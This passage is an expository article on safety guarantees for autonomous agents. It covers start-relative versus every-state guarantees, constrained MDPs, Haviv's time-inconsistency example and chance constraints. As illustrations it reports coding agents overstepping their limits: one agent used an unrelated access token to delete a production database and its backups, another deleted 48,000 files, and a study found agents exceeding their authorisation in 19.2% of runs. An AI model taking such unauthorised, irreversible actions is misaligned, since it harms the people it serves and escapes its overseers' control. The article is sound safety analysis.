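# Safety guarantees from every reachable state, not only from the start

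## What a safety guarantee promises, and from which situations

A safety guarantee is a claim, backed by a proof or a computation, that an automated system will stay out of some set of harmful situations. Engineers want such guarantees for robots and self-driving cars, and more recently for software agents that use language models to read files and run commands on a person's behalf. Each guarantee holds from particular starting situations. A start-relative guarantee covers an agent that begins in a given situation, or in one drawn at random from a given distribution. An every-state guarantee holds from each situation in a specified set, however the agent got there, including through its own mistake or an outside disturbance.

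Published work often gives little prominence to the starting states on which a guarantee depends. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, reviewed 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and extracted 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common kind, and many of the safety claims held only inside a declared region of starting states. Li and colleagues worry that a result may not carry over when the system starts elsewhere, and that users may assume a global property nobody demonstrated, though they do not think the restriction makes the results invalid. They recommend labeling each guarantee as dependent on the starting state or independent of it, and reporting how large the starting region is.

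### States, policies and failure

A state is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. For a car nearing an obstacle, the state may be just its distance from the obstacle and its speed. For a language-model agent, the state includes the transcript so far, the files it can access, and its permissions. In each state the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and the process repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Because of the randomness, one policy can produce many trajectories from the same state.

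The failure set contains the states that count as harm and that the agent must never enter. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) defines safety as the ability of a policy to keep the system away from this set. A state is reachable if the agent has a positive chance of visiting it, which depends on the policy and on the disturbances one allows for. Software verification relies heavily on reachability. A safety property there requires that "something bad never happens", and the standard test, set out in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026), is to add an error state to the model and check whether the system can reach it.

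A state outside the failure set can still lead into it whatever the agent does. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of emergency braking. A car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ m/s, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If the car is 30 metres from a wall and heading towards it at that speed, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash, so its state is doomed. For this reason, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the states that meet a safety constraint now from the states from which a given policy will keep meeting it.

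### A file-maintenance agent

Suppose an agent tidies a company's file store. From Start it moves to Normal with probability 98%. With probability 2% an accident takes it to Elevated, where it holds broad write permissions that it does not need. Normal leads to Done. In Elevated, the agent can either revoke the permissions and return to Normal, or carry on with the job, which leads to Queued with probability 40% and to Done otherwise. In Queued, the system has scheduled a deletion that nobody can cancel, so Queued always leads to Lost. The failure set contains only Lost.

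Write $p_\pi(s)$ for the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ ever enters the failure set, counting a state already in that set as 1. A careless policy carries on in Elevated, so

$$p_{\text{careless}}(\text{Start}) = 0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.008.$$

A careful policy revokes the permissions instead.

| State | Failure probability, careless policy | Failure probability, careful policy |
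|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8% | 0 |
| Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Elevated | 40% | 0 |
| Queued | 100% | 100% |
| Lost | 100% | 100% |
| Done | 0 | 0 |

Out of 1,000 jobs under the careless policy, about 20 pass through Elevated and 8 end in Lost. Someone deciding whether to run the agent at all might reasonably use the 8 in 1,000 figure, but once they notice that the agent holds the wrong permissions, they need the 40% chance of ending in Lost from Elevated.

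A coding agent was in much the same position in April 2026 at PocketOS, which runs a platform for rental businesses. The agent hit a credential mismatch during a task and, according to Techlomedia (2026), did not stop or ask for help. It found an access token in an unrelated file, with broad permissions over the company's cloud infrastructure. It then deleted, with one command, a storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Finding the token corresponds to entering Elevated. Nothing corresponded to Queued, so there was no interval in which a person could have seen the loss coming.

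Elevated is outside the failure set because holding a permission does no damage until the agent uses it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents use powers that nobody meant them to use. Its sandbox deliberately left unauthorised actions possible, because being able to delete files is different from being authorised to delete them. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models.

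### Five scopes

A guarantee has a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest failure probability it allows, and a scope, the set of states from which it holds. The table below applies five scopes to the two policies, with the tolerance set at 1%. $R_\pi$ is the set of states that policy $\pi$ can reach from Start, and $R_\pi^D$ is the larger set it can reach when disturbances from a class $D$ can also occur. Here $D$ contains one disturbance, an unplanned move from Normal to Elevated.

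| Scope | Requirement | Careless policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One start | $p_\pi(\text{Start}) \le \varepsilon$ | Meets it (0.8%) | Meets it |
| A distribution $\mu$ of starts (98% Normal, 2% Elevated) | $\sum_s \mu(s)\,p_\pi(s) \le \varepsilon$ | Meets it (0.8%) | Meets it |
| Every state the policy itself can reach | $p_\pi(s) \le \varepsilon$ for all $s \in R_\pi$ | Fails | Meets it |
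| Every state reachable under perturbation | $p_\pi(s) \le \varepsilon$ for all $s \in R_\pi^D$ | Fails | Meets it |
| Every state where safety is still possible | $p_\pi(s) \le \varepsilon$ for Start, Normal, Elevated and Done | Fails | Meets it |

The same requirement can pass or fail depending on which states it covers. PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, can check whether the probability of reaching an error state is below 0.01. According to PRISM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program now gives the result for the initial state by default, whereas older versions reported whether the property was true for all states. The careless policy would pass the current default check and fail the old one.

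An average over a distribution of starting states can hide a dangerous state among many harmless ones. Ma and colleagues raise this objection in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error on a reward signal. They argue that a constraint on the average lets any particular starting state be unsafe and gives no way to tell which ones are. The alternative is to require the bound to hold from each possible start separately. PRISM does this when a model has several initial states. According to its *Property Specification*, a bound is true only if it holds from all of them. The careless policy fails this requirement because of its 40% from Elevated.

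Requiring a failure probability of at most 1% from every state the policy can reach amounts to allowing no chance of failure. If the policy has any chance of failing, it can reach a failure state, and from there the probability of failure is 1. An every-state guarantee that allows some chance of failure therefore has to leave out certain states, which is one reason to always name the set of states it covers. PRISM can do this with a filter that restricts the check to reachable states with a chosen label, such as "safe".

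A guarantee under perturbation depends on which disturbances the designer included. One way to establish it is to find a robustly invariant set. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses such a set $S$. From any state in $S$, every disturbance in the assumed class leaves the system in $S$, so if $S$ contains no failure state, a system that starts in $S$ never fails. Start, Normal, Elevated and Done form such a set for the careful policy. If the class also included a disturbance that put the agent straight into Queued, no policy could give the guarantee.

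The last scope in the table is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. It excludes Queued, where it is already too late to rule out failure. Massiani and colleagues call a policy "safe from the state $x$" if it never fails when it starts at $x$, and simply "safe" if this holds for every state in the viability kernel. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the same requirement because safety is the priority, and adds that a policy that stays safe over a larger region has more room to find reward. If the tolerance is zero, the guarantee cannot extend beyond the kernel, because every policy has some chance of failing from the states outside it.

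### When failure has probability zero

Start-relative and every-state guarantees coincide when a policy has zero probability of failure from its start, because it then also has zero probability of failure from every state it reaches with positive probability.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent starts in $s_0$ and has probability $q > 0$ of being in state $s$ after some number of steps. One way to fail from $s_0$ is to be in $s$ at that step and fail from there. The state contains everything that affects the future, so the chance of failing from $s$ is $p_\pi(s)$ whichever path led to it. Therefore

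$$p_\pi(s_0) \ge q \, p_\pi(s).$$

If the left side is zero, then $p_\pi(s)$ must be zero, because $q$ is not.

*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) proves a recursion that gives the same conclusion one step at a time. The probability of ever failing equals the probability of damage on the next transition plus the average probability of failing from the state after it. Since none of these quantities can be negative, a total of zero means that each possible next state has failure probability zero, and so does each state after that. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) similarly concludes that a policy that never fails must have zero probability of reaching any state in which no choice of actions can rule out failure; the careful policy, for example, never visits Queued.

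The definition of the state has to be complete, and "failure" has to mean failure at any later time. If the agent's behaviour in Elevated depends on an earlier message, that message belongs in the state. A planner that checks only the next $n$ steps can find a safe plan now and discover after one step that the new $n$-step window ends in a collision. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a policy "initially feasible" in a state if it meets the constraints over such a window, and notes that this gives no guarantee for the states that follow.

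### Where the guarantees part

Allowing even a little failure is enough to separate the two. Rearranging the inequality gives

$$p_\pi(s) \le \frac{p_\pi(s_0)}{q}.$$

A start-relative guarantee also limits the risk from later states, but the limit is weaker for rarer states. For the careless policy, the bound at Elevated is $0.008/0.02 = 0.4$, which equals the true value because every failure passes through Elevated. If Elevated came up only once in 1,000 jobs, a guarantee of at most 0.8% from Start would place no limit on what the agent did there.

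Designers should not always insist on zero. Zero is achievable in the example because revoking the permissions always works. If the command failed one time in a hundred and left the agent with no safe option, no policy could guarantee zero from Elevated, and a designer would have to choose a tolerance and say where it applies.

The guarantees also differ when a perturbation moves the agent off the states its designers expected. Suppose a change to the company's login system raises the chance of Elevated from 2% to 20%, and nobody updates the model. The careless policy now fails from Start with probability $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$, ten times the promised rate. Its failure probability from Elevated is still 40%. The careful policy still fails with probability zero.

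This can happen even to a start-relative guarantee with zero tolerance. If the designers had believed that Elevated was impossible, they could have proved that the careless policy never fails from Start. The coincidence result would then have covered Normal and Done, but not Elevated, which the policy could not reach in their model. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) explicitly states a premise of this kind. In its setup, a safety component restricts a controller to approved actions, and "stuck" states are those that are not yet unsafe but offer no approved action. The proof assumes that the controller cannot reach any stuck state from its initial state. Without that assumption, it gives no lower bound on safety.

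An every-state guarantee is more robust here because it covers an agent that ends up in an unexpected state within the named set, but it does not automatically cover changes in how the world works. If the login change also broke the command for revoking permissions, the careful policy's zero from Elevated would no longer hold, unless the designers had included that fault among the disturbances.

In the remaining case, failure has already happened. From Lost, $p_\pi$ equals 1 under every policy, so it is the same whether the agent stops and tells the owner or goes on to delete the next file store. The 0.8% from Start doesn't reflect this difference either, because each of these trajectories counts as one failure. Yet the difference may account for most of the harm. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At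 a steady rate, stopping ten seconds after the first deletion would have saved roughly nine files in ten.

Whether a guarantee can cover the time after damage occurs depends on how failure is modeled. Castellano and colleagues end the trajectory at the first damage, which leaves nothing afterwards to guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) instead lets damage accumulate and requires the total along a trajectory to stay below a fixed number of units, with probability one. A policy that ignores past damage is not adequate for this problem, so the agent has to keep a running count. Once that count is part of the state, an every-state guarantee can start from "one file store lost" and treat further losses as the failure to avoid.

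## Limits on average cost, computed from the start

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses a start-relative guarantee. The designer assigns a cost to harmful events and limits the average total cost of an episode. The average covers the possible starting states and everything that might happen afterwards, so a policy can do serious harm in some episodes and still meet the limit.

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a limit $d$. In the usual form, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

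$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \mu,\,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, and $J_r$ is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later events count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, harm at step 100 counts about 37% as much as harm at step 0. Other versions, which also apply the limit from the start, add up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps or use the long-run average cost per step.

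In the file-maintenance example, suppose that entering Lost costs 1, everything else costs 0, and there is no discounting, so $J_c$ is the probability of ending in Lost. Suppose also that carrying on in Elevated earns more reward than stopping to revoke the permissions. With a limit of 1%, the careless policy is optimal, since its expected cost is 0.8%. With a limit of 0.4%, the optimal policy is to carry on in Elevated half the time, at random, which gives an expected cost of $0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.004$. Whenever this policy carries on, the company faces the same 40% chance of losing its files as under the careless policy.

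### Why this became the standard formulation

The older way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), object that nobody can know beforehand which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable level of safety directly. Ray and colleagues called constrained Markov decision processes the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable, and *SteinGate* (2026) still calls them the typical formulation.

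Problems with limits on average cost are also convenient to solve. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of the popularity of these limits to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward. An algorithm can therefore train on the combined signal $r - \lambda c$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ while the average cost is over the limit and lowering it otherwise. This approach, called the Lagrangian method, needs little more than an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the numbers of states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known, the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

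This convenience also led researchers to use the formulation for language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) want every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limit the average cost instead. Human raters judged Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, to be more helpful and less harmful after training with their method.

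A prompt is a starting state, so averaging cost over prompts lets safe responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their simplest example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, so the average is below zero even though the second response is unsafe. They also found a model whose average cost was within the limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. Peng and colleagues reduced the number of unsafe responses by counting every negative cost as zero, so that the average can be zero only if no response is unsafe.

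If the limit is above zero, low costs in some episodes can still offset high costs in others, even if no cost is negative. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee as statistical. In its example of a process with a maximum temperature, the constraint keeps the expected cost of overheating below a threshold over many episodes, but it does not forbid any particular instance of overheating.

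### Haviv's example

Without a constraint, a policy that picks the best action in each state is optimal from every start, so the problem description can omit the starting distribution, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes. This is a form of Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

The principle can fail when there is a limit on average cost. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows this with an example that has only one decision, which Chong, Miller and Adaska analyse in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The system starts in state $x$. With probability 50% it enters chain 1, a group of states that it can never leave, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise it goes to state $y$, where the agent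 chooses between action $a$, which leads to chain 2, and action $b$, which leads to chain 3. The system can't leave these chains either. The long-run frequency of bad states, averaged over the possible outcomes, must not exceed 12.5%.

| Choice at $y$ | Reward per step afterwards | Bad-state frequency from $y$ | Bad-state frequency from $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $10 | 0.05 | $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$ |
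| $b$ | $20 | 0.10 | $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.15$ |

An agent that starts in $x$ must plan to choose $a$, because $b$ would break the limit. An agent that starts in $y$ should choose $b$, which is within the limit and gives twice the reward. But once the first agent reaches $y$, both agents face the same future. The first agent may not choose $b$ only because of chain 1, which is no longer possible for either agent.

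### Residual slack

Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal at $y$, but for a problem with a different limit. Suppose the agent follows its optimal policy from $x$ and has probability $q$ of being in $y$ at a given time. Let $\bar{c}$ be the long-run cost to expect if it is anywhere else at that time. The limit at $x$ requires $q\,J_c(y) + (1-q)\,\bar{c} \le d$, where $J_c(y)$ is the long-run cost from $y$. The cost that this leaves for $y$ is therefore at most

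$$d_y = \frac{d - (1-q)\,\bar{c}}{q}.$$

Their theorem states that, under standard optimality conditions, the policy that was optimal from $x$ with limit $d$ is also optimal from $y$ with limit $d_y$. They call the difference between the two limits residual slackness. In Haviv's example $d_y = (0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05$, which only action $a$ meets. The possibility of chain 1 has used up 0.075 of the limit. (Costs incurred on the way to $y$ do not appear in the formula, because a finite number of steps makes no difference to a long-run average.)

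This preserves a version of Bellman's principle, but the limit at $y$ now depends on what might have happened instead of reaching $y$. In *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023) reject the approach for safety problems because they do not think a safety guarantee should change with past outcomes.

Chong and colleagues have their own doubts, which they bring out with a second example. A person holds a lottery ticket and wants to limit the expected frequency of being broke before retirement to 0.3. Someone who loses the lottery and lives modestly is broke with frequency 0.2, while a loser who buys a yacht anyway is broke with frequency 0.4. A winner can save the money or squander it. If $w$ is the chance of winning and losers live modestly, the formula allows a winner to be broke with frequency

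$$\frac{0.3 - (1-w) \times 0.2}{w} = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{w}.$$

The smaller the chance of winning, the more recklessly the plan allows a winner to behave. When $w = 1/8$, the plan permits certain ruin for winners, because $\tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 1 = 0.3$. Chong and colleagues put the threshold for squandering at $1/11$, but their own figures give $1/8$. At $1/11$ their slack term equals −1, but −0.7 is enough because certain ruin exceeds the limit by only 0.7. In a realistic lottery, the plan in effect places no limit on winners. Squandering is no safer after a win, but winners are so rare that their behavior barely changes the average.

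The reckless branch doesn't have to be rare. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that must cross a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would do 10 units of damage. Tunnel B is certainly clear. The limit on expected damage is 5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A, the expected damage there is 8; if it indicates none, the expected damage is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected damage of 5, which is within the limit, and is the optimal policy. Half the time, then, the rover drives into a tunnel that is probably rocky when it could have taken a clear one. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They attribute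 it to how the problem is posed, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

### Plans that an agent would not stick to

In each of these examples, an agent that reapplied the original limit partway through would abandon its plan, even though the plan had accounted for everything that had happened. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. The classic treatment is Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), about a person whose later preferences will differ from their present ones. Strotz saw two sensible responses, which are to commit to the plan in advance or to choose the best plan that the later self will be willing to carry out.

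Here the agent's preferences stay the same, and the inconsistency comes from the constraint. Chong and colleagues apply to Haviv's example a definition of consistency proposed by Alexander Shapiro, who works on optimisation under uncertainty. It requires that the best decision in every state not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows to be impossible from then on. The choice of $a$ at $y$ fails this test because it depends on chain 1. A looser version is that nobody should need to revise a good plan later. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, find that version vague because it doesn't specify the criterion for judging the plan at the later stage. Haviv's plan needs no revision at $y$ if the limit there is 0.05, but it does if the limit is 0.125.

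The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a stronger requirement than time consistency, which concerns only states that the plan can reach. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response in every subgame, including those that the players never enter if they all follow their strategies. The aim was to exclude threats that nobody would carry out. For a single agent, the equivalent is a policy that is optimal from every state, including those it never reaches.

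Every unconstrained problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that meets Selten's demand, but a constrained problem need not have one, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) explains. A start-relative limit also requires little in states that the agent does not expect to visit. The variables in the linear program for constrained problems measure how often the agent takes each action in each state. Where these are all zero, the solver can fill in any action. The residual-slack formula does not help there either, because $q$ is zero. If the file-maintenance agent's designers wrongly rule out Elevated, no value of $d$ requires the agent to revoke its permissions there.

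### Proposed repairs

Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, identify the property a constraint needs to avoid undermining a plan later. A policy that satisfies the constraint now must still satisfy it in every state it may reach. A cap on the largest possible total cost has this property, since new information can rule out bad outcomes but never add any. A cap on expected cost generally lacks it, because bad news raises the expected cost.

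Haviv proposed a sample-path constraint, which Ross and Varadarajan had studied in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). It requires the long-run cost to stay within the limit with probability one, not just on average over outcomes. A policy then meets the constraint from $x$ only if it also meets it from every state it can reach. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money but still allows some spending. Chong and colleagues show that, in a variant of the example, a winner may buy a yacht because a winner can afford one, while a loser may not.

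However, as Haviv himself pointed out, no policy satisfies the sample-path constraint in the problem that prompted it. From $x$ there is a 50% chance of entering chain 1, where the bad-state frequency is 0.2 whatever the agent does, which is over the limit of 0.125.

Ho and colleagues propose a less strict rule for agents that cannot observe their state fully. At every point in an episode, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must be within the original limit. The rover may then enter tunnel A after a "clear" reading, when the expected damage is 2, but not after a "rocky" one. It can still hit rocks after a clear reading, but the low expected damage in that case no longer justifies entering after a rocky reading. In Haviv's example, though, no policy satisfies this rule either, because the expected frequency in chain 1 is also 0.2.

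To repair this, Chong and colleagues prefer to constrain only what a decision can affect. Nothing the agent does at $y$ influences whether the system enters chain 1, so they would put no limit on chain 1 and separate limits of 0.125 on chains 2 and 3. Action $b$ is then permitted and optimal from both $x$ and $y$. However, the overall frequency from $x$ rises to 0.15. This hardly matters if 0.125 was the designer's rough idea of reasonable behaviour, but it violates the requirement if the figure came from a contract or regulation that covers the whole operation.

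*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) replaces the single number with a reference policy. A new policy is acceptable if its expected cost is no higher than the reference policy's from every state. The reference policy itself always meets this condition, so an acceptable policy always exists, and a branch with unavoidable risk automatically gets a higher limit. In Haviv's example, the limit in chain 1 would be 0.2. But the actions allowed at $y$ depend on the reference policy. If it chooses $a$, the limit at $y$ is 0.05 and $b$ is forbidden; if it chooses $b$, $b$ is acceptable.

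### The case for a limit set at the start

A limit that applies from the start lets the agent make up for unavoidable risk in one branch by taking extra care in another. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines that all begin in $x$, and has enough repair crews for 125 machines in bad states at a time. About 500 machines enter chain 1, and on average 100 of those are in a bad state. If the other 500 choose $a$, they add an average of 25, which the crews can just handle. If they choose $b$, they add 50, which is too many. A machine in $y$ will never enter chain 1, but it shares the repair crews with machines that did. With a single machine and no shared resource, the caution at $y$ is much harder to justify.

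Tercan and Ozay prove a result that puts this advantage in general terms. Let $V^*(\mu)$ be the highest reward that an agent can achieve when the limit applies to the average over starting states drawn from $\mu$, and let $V^*(s)$ be the highest it can achieve when it always starts in $s$ and must meet the limit from there. If every one of these separate problems has a solution, then

$$V^*(\mu) \ge \sum_s \mu(s)\,V^*(s).$$

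An agent that obeys the limit from each start separately also obeys it on average, so pooling the starts can only add options. The pooled problem can be solvable even when some of the separate problems are not, as in Haviv's example, where no agent in chain 1 could meet the limit.

The limit can also be a commitment, the first of Strotz's two responses. If an operator has promised that the frequency from $x$ will be at most 0.125, an agent that reconsiders at $y$ and switches to $b$ breaks the promise.

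Reconsidering can even leave the agent worse off in every possible outcome. Osogami and Morimura give the example of a traveller who wants the shortest average journey with a variance of at most 360 square minutes. Traffic is busy on 20% of days. The main route takes 60 minutes in normal traffic and 120 in busy traffic, a variance of 576. The traveller can instead drive to a junction, find out how heavy the traffic is, and then either rejoin the main route or take a back road. Rejoining the main route makes the whole journey 65 minutes in normal traffic and 125 in busy traffic. Taking the back road makes it 70 minutes in normal traffic, and usually 80 but sometimes 160 in busy traffic.

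The best plan is to go to the junction, rejoin the main route if traffic is normal, and take the back road if it is busy. This plan takes 71.2 minutes on average, with a variance of 358.5. On a busy day, however, the variance of the back road alone is over 1,000, so a traveller who applies the variance limit again at the junction will rejoin the main route on busy days too. Going to the junction and then rejoining takes five minutes longer than the main route in any traffic, and its variance from the start is 576, which exceeds the original limit.

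The traveller's limit is on variance, but the same thing can happen with a limit on average cost. In a simplified version of the rover problem, sticking to a plan to use tunnel A gives an expected reward of 12, while choosing tunnel B at the outset gives 10. A rover that sets out for A but replans after a "rocky" reading will switch to B, and Ho and colleagues show that its expected reward is lower than if it had chosen B from the start.

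A commitment of this kind can fail if the probabilities used to compute it are wrong. Tercan and Ozay derive bounds on how much reward a policy loses when the starting distribution changes, but for simplicity they mainly consider distributions under which the policy still meets its constraints. In the lottery, a change in the distribution can break the constraint. Suppose the planner believes that the chance of winning is 1/8 and lets winners ruin themselves. If the true chance is 1/4, the expected frequency of being broke is $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.4$, which is over the limit of 0.3. A plan that held winners to 0.3 as well would have met the limit whatever the chance of winning.

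## Limits on the probability of failure

Two policies can cause the same harm on average but have very different chances of causing serious harm. Suppose a steady file-maintenance agent loses one file on every job, while an erratic one loses 100 files on one job in 100 and none on the others. Both lose one file per job on average, so a limit on average harm cannot distinguish them. If the company can cope with losing up to five files on a job, the steady agent never exceeds that threshold and the erratic agent exceeds it on 1% of jobs. A chance constraint limits the probability that harm exceeds a set threshold, so it can allow the steady agent and rule out the erratic one.

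Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write the constraint as

$$\Pr_\pi\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $d$ is the threshold for the total cost of an episode and $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it that the designer will accept. If only failure has a cost and $d$ is zero, the constraint becomes $p_\pi(s_0) \le \delta$, a limit on the probability of ever failing.

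A chance constraint does not limit how far the cost exceeds the threshold. An agent that loses all 48,000 files on 1% of jobs satisfies the same constraint as the erratic agent. In *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints*, Schießl, Ou and colleagues (2026) therefore extend a method for chance constraints to other measures of risk, such as the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average outcome in a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst 1% of jobs, this average is one file for the steady agent, 100 for the erratic agent and 48,000 for the agent that loses them all.

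### Per episode, per step, or from the current state

A 0.1% limit on the probability of failure can mean different things, depending on the period it covers and the point from which the probability is calculated. An episode limit covers any failure during the episode. A step limit applies to each step separately, but still uses only what the designer knew at the start. A current-state limit covers the near future, and the agent must meet it in every state it visits.

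| Limit of 0.1% | Requirement | Largest possible chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Episode limit | $\Pr(\text{violation at any step} \mid s_0) \le 0.001$ | 0.1% |
| Step limit | $\Pr(\text{violation at step } t \mid s_0) \le 0.001$ for each $t$ | 100% |
| Current-state limit, one step ahead | $\Pr(\text{violation at the next step} \mid s_t) \le 0.001$ in each state visited | 63.2% |

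Step limits are common in control engineering, where a violation is often temporary, such as a room that gets too warm for a while. If every run is too warm at exactly one of its 1,000 steps, and these steps are evenly spread, then only 0.1% of runs are too warm at any given moment, yet no run avoids a violation. If instead the same 0.1% of runs are too warm throughout, the other 99.9% have no violation at all. A step limit permits both. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, choose step limits and note that a joint requirement on all steps would be much more restrictive. (The difference disappears when failure is permanent. A run that has failed by the last step is still in the failure set then, so the limit at the last step is also an episode limit.)

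With a current-state limit, the agent survives each step with probability at least 0.999, whatever has happened before. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is then at least $0.999^{1000}$, or 36.8%, so its chance of failing can be as high as 63.2%.

Looking further ahead does not solve this. Suppose an agent never enters a state from which its chance of failing in the next 100 steps is over 1%. Even within this limit, its chance of having failed can reach 63% after 10,000 steps and 99% after 46,000. For an agent that runs indefinitely, keeping the total chance of failure within 1% requires the limit to shrink over time, for example from 0.5% for the first 100 steps to 0.25% for the next 100, and so on. This is possible only if the agent can keep getting safer.

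When an episode has a known maximum length, a designer can divide the episode's limit by the number of steps. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the expected cost of the next step must be at most $d_0/T$ in every state, where $d_0$ is the limit for the episode and $T$ its maximum length. Any policy that meets this condition also meets the episode limit, but Chow and colleagues warn that the condition can be much stricter. In the file-maintenance example, no policy can meet it, because Queued always leads to Lost. This rules out even the careful policy, which never visits Queued. Exempting Queued makes the condition useless, because the careless policy would then pass, since no action in Elevated leads directly to Lost.

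### What a limit from the start permits later

An episode limit avoids the accumulation problem, but it can permit a large risk from a state that the agent seldom reaches. A guarantee from the start restricts the risk from later states less and less as those states become rarer. If the agent reaches state $s$ with probability $p$, an episode limit of $\delta$ guarantees only that

$$p_\pi(s) \le \frac{\delta}{p}.$$

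If $p \le \delta$, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the limit does not restrict what happens from $s$.

In the file-maintenance example, the agent reaches Elevated in 2% of jobs. A 1% limit on the probability of failure from Start therefore guarantees only that the probability of failure from Elevated is at most $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$. The careless policy fails from Elevated with probability 40%, so it meets the limit.

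A designer could try to fix this by lowering the limit from Start. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of failure from Elevated, the limit from Start would have to be $0.02 \times 0.01$, or one failure in 5,000 jobs. For a situation that comes up once in 100,000 jobs, the limit would have to be one in 10 million. Limiting the risk from that situation directly is usually more practical.

A limit $\delta$ on the probability that an episode fails also limits how often an agent gets into serious danger. Suppose a share $r$ of episodes reach some state from which the chance of failure is at least $\eta$. At least $r\eta$ of all episodes then fail, so $r \le \delta/\eta$. With a limit of 1%, at most 2% of episodes ever reach a state from which the chance of failure is at least 50%, and at most 10% reach one where it is at least 10%. This is useful for deciding whether to start the agent, but someone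 who finds the agent already in such a state can conclude only that reaching it was supposed to be rare.

### Turning a probability into an average cost

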